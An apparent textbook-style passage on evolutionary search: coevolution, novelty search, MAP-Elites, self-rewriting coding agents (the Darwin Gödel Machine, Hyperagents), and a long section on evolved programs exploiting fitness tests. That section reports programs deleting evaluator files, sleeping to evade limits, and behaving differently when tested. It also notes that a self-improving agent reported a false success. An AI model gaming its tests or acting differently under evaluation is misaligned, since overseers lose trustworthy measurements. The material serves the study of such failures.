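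The researchers then made the game easier for one side. In one population, 75% of mutations set a digit to 1, and in the other only 25% did. Both populations improved at first but then disengaged. Suppose players on one side have 60 to 65 ones and players on the other have 40 to 45. Everyone on the stronger side scores 1 and everyone on the weaker side scores 0, so a player with 45 ones has no advantage over one with 40. Selection stops, and mutation moves the two populations towards 75 and 25 ones.

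### Keeping the contest informative

The simplest remedy for cycling is an archive of past opponents. The "hall of fame", which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997, saves the best member of each generation. Later candidates face these champions as well as their current opponents. In the example with three players, suppose the archive contains A and B. C beats A but loses to B, so it gets half the points. A beats B and draws with its own copy, so it gets three quarters, and C no longer replaces A.

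An archive can also delay disengagement, because a population that loses to every current opponent may still win some contests against old ones. But testing gets slower as the archive grows. More selective archives therefore keep only unique members that no other member Pareto-dominates.

Another remedy changes what tests earn. A test that every solver fails is as uninformative as one that every solver passes, whereas a test that half of them pass separates the population into two groups. Cartlidge and Bullock's "reduced virulence" method takes x, the share of contests that a test wins, and converts it into the score

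f = 2x/v − x²/v²

The experimenter sets v between 0.5 and 1, and the score is highest when x equals v:

| Share of contests won | Score at v = 1 | Score at v = 0.75 | Score at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At v = 1, a test's fitness always rises as it defeats more solvers. At v = 0.5, selection favours tests that about half the solvers can pass, and a test that none can pass has zero fitness.

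v is hard to choose in advance because the experimenter may not know which side has the easier task, and this can change during a run. A later method adjusts v automatically every generation. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge propose an alternative that needs no tuning. Whenever the gap between the two populations' average scores widens, their method replaces some of the leading population's best members with its worst, and does the opposite in the trailing population. They report that it finds solutions about as well as other techniques and is better at keeping the populations engaged.

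These adjustments must be made before one side wins everything. If every test defeats every solver, all tests have x = 1 and receive the same score whatever the value of v. The replacement method also has no effect then.

### Robots that mislead and conceal

Opponents can affect a candidate's fitness without meeting it in a formal contest. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated robots that searched for food in groups of ten. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points at the poison. They could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not directly lower a robot's score, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could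 lose its place.

The robots in a group were either genetically identical or unrelated, and selection acted on either groups or individuals. Each of the four combinations had 20 runs of 500 generations. In three of the combinations, groups did better with lights than without. When genetically identical robots evolved under group selection, they signalled near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other 8.

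Unrelated robots under individual selection were the exception. In all 20 runs, these robots tended to light up far from the food, and their groups did worse than groups without lights. Yet in 17 runs the robots were attracted to blue light. The researchers suggest that robots first flashed at random and gathered at the food, so the light was brightest there. Attraction to light therefore evolved early, and flashing elsewhere then reduced competition at the food. Floreano and colleagues call this signalling deceptive. But each robot's controller was a network with only 30 connections, so the word describes the signal's effect on other robots and doesn't imply intention.

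Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied unrelated robots that were selected individually. When the robots were forced to flash at random, the light from those crowded around the food revealed its location, and robots evolved to follow the light. When flashing could evolve, the light's information about the food's location peaked at generation 16, then fell sharply as robots evolved to flash less near the food than elsewhere.

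Concealment never became complete, however. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half of the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As the light becomes less informative about where the food is, other robots respond to it less, so a robot loses less by flashing near the food. Eventually, selection against flashing there is only strong enough to offset the new mutations that cause it.

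### Environments as opponents

The changing test can also be an environment. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* generates environments together with the agents that learn to solve them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional obstacle course, where POET can change the kinds of obstacle and their difficulty. Solutions to earlier courses are meant to serve as stepping stones to harder ones. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the environments can branch into an expanding tree of challenges rather than form a single sequence.

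Disengagement is a particular danger for this kind of system because a wall that no walker can climb is much easier to build than one slightly too high for the current walkers. Rewarding environments only for defeating agents would soon fill the population with impossible courses, while rewarding them only for being different could produce endless courses from which the walkers learn nothing. According to *Enhanced POET*, the original system still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimization.

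### Core War with an LLM

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors fight in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The last warrior running wins, and a warrior can stop an opponent by, for example, overwriting its code with an instruction that halts it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their relative fitness.

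The surviving warriors share a fixed number of points at each step of a battle. If a battle between two warriors is worth two points in total and one dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A warrior can therefore score more by living longer or by eliminating its opponent sooner.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against fixed targets, with a separate run of 1,000 iterations for each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior that the LLM wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of the human ones on average. Together, the evolved warriors beat or drew with 96.3% of the human ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% on average. Most were therefore specialists that did badly against other opponents.

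In the full method, each round evolves a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds, which do not change. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 different starting warriors and measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors it beat or drew with. Average generality against these unseen opponents rose over the rounds. One warrior, which the researchers picked as an example of a strong result, beat 80.13% of them and beat or drew with 84.54%.

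Warriors became more general even when each new one faced only the previous champion. But when new warriors faced as many as ten earlier champions instead of one, the number of trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A fell by 77%. This is good evidence that archives of past champions reduce cycling, as their designers intended.

The evidence that changing opponents cause generality is weaker. Each round starts from the earlier champions, so later warriors are also the result of more search. Running the same total number of iterations against one fixed opponent would show how much of the gain comes from the extra search.

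Champions from different runs also became more similar in their results against each human warrior, but not in their code. This convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. Within a run, champions changed less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the next warrior's opponents. If the starting warrior counts as the first champion, the second is half of the opponents, but the tenth is only a tenth. Keeping every past champion in the archive therefore reduces cycling, but it also gradually makes the test nearly fixed.

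## Selecting for novelty and variety

In competitive coevolution the test changes, but selection still favours candidates that do well on it. Some evolutionary algorithms instead reward candidates for differing from earlier ones, or keep the best candidate for each kind of behaviour. Researchers developed these methods because selecting for closeness to a goal can stop a population from reaching it.

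### Deceptive landscapes

On a deceptive fitness landscape, steps that raise the score can lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls her fingers apart. To escape, she must first push her fingers together. A fitness function that rewarded distance between the fingers would eliminate every candidate that pushed them together.

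Partial rewards can lead a population around such a trap, as they did for EQU in Avida, but someone has to know which intermediate steps to reward. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to name those steps in advance. Preserving diversity delays premature convergence, but it does not correct a score that rewards steps away from the goal.

### Picbreeder

The idea of selecting for novelty came from Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley and his students built at the University of Central Florida. A user saw 15 variations of an image, picked one, and then saw 15 variations of that. A small network generated each image, and picking an image produced mutated copies of its network.

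Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes how Stanley was breeding an image of an alien face on a website in 2007 when its round eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels. He kept breeding it and got an image of a sports car. When he traced the ancestry of other good images on the site, nearly all had come from images that looked completely different.

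The researchers later had a program evolve towards images that users had already published. According to UCF (2015), the program ran for thousands of generations, always choosing parents that looked more like the target. UCF reported that the outcome confirmed that people find such images more easily when they are not looking for them. Woolley and Stanley cite Picbreeder in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* when they ask whether setting an objective in advance does harm.

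Picbreeder's users bred images that a program often failed to reproduce when given them as targets, but this is weaker evidence for searching without a goal than it looks. The program had to match one particular image, while Kenneth Stanley, who bred a picture of a car on the site, would have accepted any car, or something else entirely. A gallery of good images also leaves out everyone who bred without a goal and got nothing worth publishing. And Picbreeder's users were still selecting strongly for whatever looked interesting to them.

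### Novelty search

A program can't easily measure interestingness, so Stanley and his student Joel Lehman used novelty as a proxy. Their algorithm, novelty search, gives each candidate x the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over i = 1 to k

Here μ_1 to μ_k are the k behaviours most similar to that of x, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. The experimenter chooses k and the measure of difference, dist. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), for example, uses k = 15.

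Suppose a robot's behaviour is the place in a maze where it stops, and its novelty is its average distance from its k = 3 nearest neighbours. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 1, 2 and 3 units from those neighbours, scores 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from its neighbours, scores 11, even if the dead end is closer to the exit. As its descendants fill the corridor, the score for stopping there falls. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold when it first appears goes into the archive, so the population gains little by returning to places it has left.

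Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why a search for novelty often does not wander forever. First, many different genotypes produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than genotypes. Second, they used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. With a two-legged robot, for example, the search soon runs out of new ways to fall over and can then find new behaviours only by keeping the robot upright.

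### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot that had six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. One version of the program selected robots for novelty, measured by where they stopped. Another selected them for stopping close to the goal, and a third chose parents at random. Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run:

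| Selection | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage in the paper reports 4 successes, not 3, for selecting on closeness to the goal in the hard maze.) The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and robots selected for closeness got stuck in them, so the score was no more useful than choosing parents at random.

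Other researchers found a similar gap. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), selecting for closeness to the goal never solved an extremely hard maze in 100 runs, while novelty search solved it 48 times. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent generations, solved it 67 times.

All of these mazes were built to be deceptive, so the results provide little evidence about how often ordinary problems are deceptive. But novelty search also did better outside mazes. When Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged walker, novelty search produced ones that walked significantly farther than those produced by selecting for distance.

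### When novelty is easy to get

When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now stop somewhere new just by leaving the maze at a slightly different angle, without getting any better at navigating around walls. Selection for closeness to the goal solved the maze in only 2 of 100 runs.

The size of the behaviour space does not by itself explain the failure. In the closed maze, the researchers also described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of only the last one. With 400 numbers per robot, the space of possible behaviours was vastly larger, yet performance did not drop significantly. They argue that this is because erratic paths usually need larger networks, which NEAT reaches later. They also tried a much coarser description, dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid and counting all robots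 in a square as the same. Novelty search then needed about three times as many evaluations but still found solutions.

A description that merges the wrong behaviours is more harmful. When Lehman and Stanley used distance from the goal as the description, robots on opposite sides of the maze could count as identical, and the success rate fell from 39 of 40 to 11 of 40. Success seems to depend on whether doing something new requires the abilities that the task requires.

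Endless novelty can also be uninteresting. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) describe a simple system by Hintze that keeps producing new entities that are all statistically much the same. For this reason they require new entities to be "interesting", though they concede that the word is vague and subjective.

### Minimal criteria

One remedy for useless novelty is a minimal criterion, a threshold that a candidate must pass to reproduce. The margin by which it passes does not matter. In the maze without outer walls, an experimenter could require robots to stop inside the original boundary, then select for novelty among those that do.

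Unlike truncation selection, a minimal criterion doesn't depend on the rest of the population. If the walking robots from the first section have to cover 1 metre, C, E and F pass, the same three that reproduced under the top-half rule. Once every robot can walk 1 metre, the criterion no longer distinguishes between them. A top-half rule would still favour longer walks, but under the minimal criterion the population can drift or follow some other pressure, such as novelty.

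The threshold is hard to set. If no candidate in the first generation passes, the bootstrap problem returns, and if all of them pass, the criterion has no effect. POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside walkers, uses two limits and admits only courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.

### MAP-Elites

Quality diversity methods keep the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour. The best-known one is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced. The experimenter first chooses a few descriptors, which are measurable features of a candidate, and divides their ranges into cells. After placing some initial candidates, the program repeats these steps:

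1. Pick a random occupied cell and copy the candidate in it, with variation.
2. Run the copy, and measure its descriptors and its score.
3. Find the cell that matches its descriptors.
4. Keep the copy if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there.

With leg swing and steps per second as descriptors, the six walking robots from the first section would fill three of six cells:

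| | Under 1.5 steps per second | 1.5 to under 2.5 | 2.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing under 30 degrees | empty | C, 4.1 metres | empty |
| Swing 30 degrees or more | F, 1.5 metres | empty | B, 0.9 metres |

E walked 2.2 metres but loses its place because C, in the same cell, walked farther. B walked only 0.9 metres but stays because D, the only other robot in its cell, walked less far. If the program then varies B and gets a robot that takes 2.6 steps per second with a swing of 28 degrees, that robot fills an empty cell even if it walks only half a metre. Selection acts only within cells, so a good candidate cannot take over the population.

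In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note that MAP-Elites needs many tests. With a grid of ten intervals per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. They note that the experimenter can fix the number of cells by using irregular regions instead of a grid. They also argue that the best candidates from different cells probably lie close together in the space of genotypes, because designs that work well have a lot in common. If so, a program could need fewer tests if it searched near the candidates it already has. The method in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) reduces the number of tests by combining MAP-Elites with a model that predicts scores.

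### A robot that recovers from damage

An archive of different solutions is useful if the best one stops working. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries. They evolved about 13,000 gaits in a simulation of the undamaged robot and described each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground.

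When researchers damaged the real robot, for instance by removing a leg, it first tried a gait that had been fast in simulation. The program measured the actual speed and lowered its predictions for that gait and similar ones. The robot then tried the gait with the best remaining prediction, and repeated this process until no untried gait had a much better prediction than the best one found. It recovered a working gait in less than two minutes without diagnosing the damage. Quanta Magazine compares this to how an animal adapts after losing a limb.

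One cell seemed impossible to fill, because it required a gait in which no foot touched the ground. Evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Selecting for speed alone would have favored this gait only if it was the fastest.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers have since applied the same ideas to AI agents. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system (DGM) evolves coding agents, each of which consists of an LLM and the code that lets it run commands and edit files. The LLM stays fixed while evolution changes the code around it, including its tools, prompts and working procedure.

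The archive starts with a single agent. In each of 80 iterations, the system does the following:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate LLM reads the parent's test logs and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

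The rule for joining is a minimal criterion, so a child that scores worse than its parent can still have descendants. In the main experiment, about half of the children met the criterion.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rises with the score, and the second falls as the agent has more working children. Three invented agents show how they combine:

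| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 22% |
| Q | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 58% |
| R | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 20% |

Agent R solves far fewer tasks than agent P but has almost the same chance of being the next parent. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, although it only counts an agent's children and does not measure whether the agent behaves differently from the others. They took inspiration from Go-Explore, a game-playing program that stores the states it reaches and returns to them to explore further. Quanta Magazine reports that Go-Explore beat the human world record at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare.

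Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
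| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. These drops resemble the harmful mutation that came just before EQU evolved.

The comparison suggests that much of the archive's benefit comes from being able to return to a good agent after a bad change, since the version that always picks the best agent reached 39.7%. Branching from weaker agents as well seems to account for roughly the last ten points. But Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot (three runs, averaging 40.7%), so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. A single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks.

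Zhang and colleagues also swapped in other LLMs to see whether the improvements depended on the original one. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini hardly helped other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. They count both results as evidence that the gains generalise, which seems too generous for Polyglot. They acknowledge that benchmarks may miss qualities people want. In a side experiment, one agent achieved a false success on its own measure.

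### Evolving the way agents improve

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into proposals for change, and the agents cannot alter it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made it part of the code that agents can rewrite. They also went beyond programming. In one task, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In another, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are median scores over five runs, on tasks that the agents had not seen during evolution:

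| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The gains on paper decisions are exaggerated because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and part of the improvement was learning the right one. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, though hyperagents needed no adapting. On the programming benchmark Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain comparable to the original DGM's.

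The researchers then moved evolved improvement procedures to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, these procedures produced agents that scored 0.630, while the original procedure typically produced none above zero. But when the procedures could keep evolving for 200 iterations, starting fresh led to a score of 0.610 and starting with a transferred procedure led to 0.640, which again was not a significant difference. The evolved procedures save time, but it's not clear that they lead to better final agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

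*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by a measure of an agent's clade (the agent together with its descendants). Such a measure can favour a mediocre agent whose descendants do well over one that, like the finely balanced walking robot in the first section, scores highly but whose descendants all fail.

### Models that judge what is interesting

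On Picbreeder, people decided what was interesting. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) brought such choices back into novelty search, but people are too slow to judge every candidate in a long run. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists OMNI and OMNI-EPIC among systems that use LLMs to keep a search interesting by human standards. In OMNI, an LLM helps choose which task an agent should learn next, favouring tasks that seem worthwhile and different from those the agent has already learned. OMNI-EPIC also has an LLM write the code for new environments.

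Unlike a distance formula, an LLM can recognise that walking to a slightly different spot is not a new skill. But its judgments are harder to inspect than an explicit measure of novelty, and if it misses a kind of novelty that matters, the search will tend to miss it too.

### Are objectives really gone?

In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, novelty search chose parents based on where each robot stopped, without using the location of the goal. Stopping position is a good measure to use when the task is to reach a place, so the experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which suggests that evolution can do without objectives. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses the same measure for its mazes and describes the objective as "absolutely abandoned". Lehman and Stanley are more careful, and say that the experimenter has to fit the measure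 of novelty to the domain.

The choice of descriptors is therefore a selection criterion. It determines which differences affect the chance of having offspring. Other differences matter only when they correlate with something being measured. If Cully and colleagues had recorded whether any part of each leg touched the ground, the elbow gait would have been in a different cell. MAP-Elites and the DGM depend even more on the experimenter's goals, because they also use a performance score.

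These methods remove the need to know the route to the goal. In the maze, the experimenter had to know that position mattered, but not that the robot should first move away from the goal. This is an advantage when the landscape is deceptive and the important differences in behaviour are easy to name. For a task such as writing good software, naming them may be as hard as writing a good fitness function. The DGM avoids the problem by relying on a benchmark score and a count of children instead of measuring differences in behaviour.

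## How evolving populations exploit their fitness tests

Fitness scores, minimal criteria and novelty measures all rely on measurements, and a candidate can do well on a measurement without having the quality the experimenter wants. Such a candidate or behaviour is called an exploit. For example, a robot evolved to walk could score well on distance by making one long lunge and then falling.

For decades, researchers mostly shared exploits as funny stories. An experimenter who found one usually fixed the test, reran the experiment and published only the final version. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts and sorted most of the exploits into two categories, badly specified fitness functions and bugs in software or hardware. Dividing them further by the flaw in the test is more useful to experimenters because it shows them what to change, although some cases fit more than one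 group.

### Cheaper ways to score

When Karl Sims first tried to evolve creatures that moved on land, he scored each one by its average ground speed over a simulated lifetime of ten seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over, and some added a somersault to travel farther.

A uniform tower that topples without sliding moves its centre sideways by half its height, so over ten seconds a 10-metre tower averages roughly 0.5 metres per second and a 20-metre tower roughly 1. Every increase in height therefore raises the score, and growing taller takes only a change in size, whereas walking requires several joints to move in coordination. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before he started measuring, so that a tower had already fallen.

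Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and his first fix to the fitness test created a new loophole. He initially scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored how high above the ground a creature raised the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some new creatures scored almost ten times higher than the earlier jumpers. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

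Evolving programs also exploit their fitness tests. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and it scores each version by the number of tests it passes. In one project the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reached the limit.

### Patterns in the test

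Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Their simulated agents met a series of objects and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that agents had to learn what to eat during their lives rather than inherit that knowledge.

In one experiment, agents had to eat food and refuse poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected, which Lehman and colleagues compare to a blind person identifying poisonous mushrooms by colour. These networks succeeded because food and poison always alternated. An agent could be right every time by eating after poison and refusing after food, without sensing the object in front of it.

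The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order, which makes the alternating rule right only half the time. They had foreseen and blocked one shortcut but left another open. They noticed the exploit because the networks were suspiciously small. The score could not have revealed it, because an agent that had learned which objects were edible would have scored equally well.

### Errors in the simulator

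Simulators approximate physics, and selection favours candidates that benefit from the errors. The first version of Sims's simulator calculated movement by a simple method that became inaccurate at high speeds. Swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he selected for jumping, creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

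Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with only a few cells evolved as a result, because their lowest cells could sink into the ground in a single step before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

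In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. An arriving aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that brake the cable. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

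The cause was numerical overflow. A computer stores numbers in a limited space, and in some formats a number that is too large wraps around to zero. With 16 binary digits, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. The evolved software created forces that would have seriously endangered a real aircraft, but they were so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentleness.

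Candidates can also exploit faults in other software around them. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student entered an evolved neural network that won many games by making an extremely distant move. The opposing programs tried to expand their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

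A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and it exploited two bugs. In the first, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The agent earned points for killing the enemy without losing a life, and could repeat this until the time limit. In the second, it completed the first level in a particular order, and the game kept adding points instead of moving on to the next level. This raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Whether the second strategy is an exploit depends on what the researchers wanted, because it achieves a high score without demonstrating skill at the game as its designers intended it.

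### Interfering with the evaluator

Some evolved programs pass a test by giving it nothing to check or by changing what it checks against. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write tests with human programmers in mind, who would be unlikely to fix a sorting program by throwing away the numbers.

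In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which it read from text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the evaluator gave perfect scores when it had no correct output to compare against.

This second exploit also gave every other program in the population a perfect score, which can ruin an experiment even if the exploit never spreads. When all scores are equal, selection stops and only drift remains, so the program that deleted the files gained no advantage over its competitors from then on.

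### Behaving differently under test

Charles Ofria used Avida to study how populations adapt to high mutation rates. Organisms in Avida replicate faster when they perform rewarded logic functions, and he wanted to separate this advantage from the advantage of tolerating mutations. He therefore tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

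Charles Ofria wanted to prevent a population of self-replicating computer programs from evolving faster replication. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated faster than their ancestors in the population.

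He changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but rates still rose, because programs evolved that performed the rewarded functions only some of the time. If a program performs a function with probability p, it has a 1 − p chance of not performing it during the test. If it gets through, it benefits from the function a share p of the time. A rough measure of the advantage is therefore

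p × (1 − p)

If a program performs the function with probability p, its benefit multiplied by its chance of passing the test is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A program that performs the function 90% of the time would benefit more but usually fail the test, and one that performs it 10% of the time would usually pass but gain little, so the product is 0.09 for both.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because he was now measuring behaviour in the same environment where he wanted to control it.

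In Avida, some fast mutants happened to halt on certain inputs, and the test deleted the fast mutants that did not. The test therefore selected for programs that could pass it without being slow, while competition for space favored programs that were fast everywhere else. This did not require the programs to represent that they were being tested.

### Constraints nobody wrote down

Earlier work using a different search method had identified two types of optical system design as probably optimal. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system that performed twice as well. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. No one had limited the thickness because no optical engineer would have considered such a lens.

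William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, perhaps similar to the hollow, ball-shaped molecules called buckyballs. The physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms served as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms on the same point. When the physicists complained that this violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result violated a different law, and they ended the collaboration.

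Marc Schoenauer's team tried to work out the composition of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They evolved layouts that scored very high on a standard criterion from geology. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with even the smallest experience of seismic data could accept them.

The experts in all three cases had the necessary knowledge, since they could see at once that the results were wrong. They had never had to write that knowledge down, because the people they normally worked with shared it.

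### Why selection finds exploits

An experimenter's intentions affect selection only through the score, so an exploit that outscores a real solution will on average leave more offspring under any scheme that favours higher scores.

Exploits also tend to come first. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted. Suppose that every design has a set of settings with ten possible values each. If an exploit needs three particular settings to be right and a real solution needs five, then one random design in 1,000 is an exploit and one in 100,000 is a real solution. The chance that at least one of n random designs is an exploit is

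1 − 0.999^n

If the exploit outscores every real solution, this is also the chance that an exploit wins:

| Designs tested | Chance that an exploit wins | Chance that a real solution is present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Even very rare exploits matter in a large search. If one design in a million exploits a flaw in the fitness test, a program that tests a million designs has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Testing more designs also makes a real solution more likely to appear, but that does not help if an exploit scores higher and the program keeps only the highest scorer.

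The formula assumes that designs are independent, which is not true in an evolving population. If partial versions of an exploit also score well, as slightly taller towers did for Sims, selection can reach the full exploit even when random sampling would almost never produce it. Once an exploit appears, its copies can take over the population within a few generations, like those of any other top scorer. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if one exploit with an inflated score dominates the choice of parents, the rest of the search becomes effectively meaningless.

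### Random error and Goodhart's law

A milder problem arises even when a test has no loophole. Suppose that

score = quality + random error

For example, walking robots may differ in how far they walk on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, while luck adds an error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve and are unrelated, luck accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over an average robot:

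| Robots tested | Winner's expected lead in score (metres) | Winner's expected lead in quality (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
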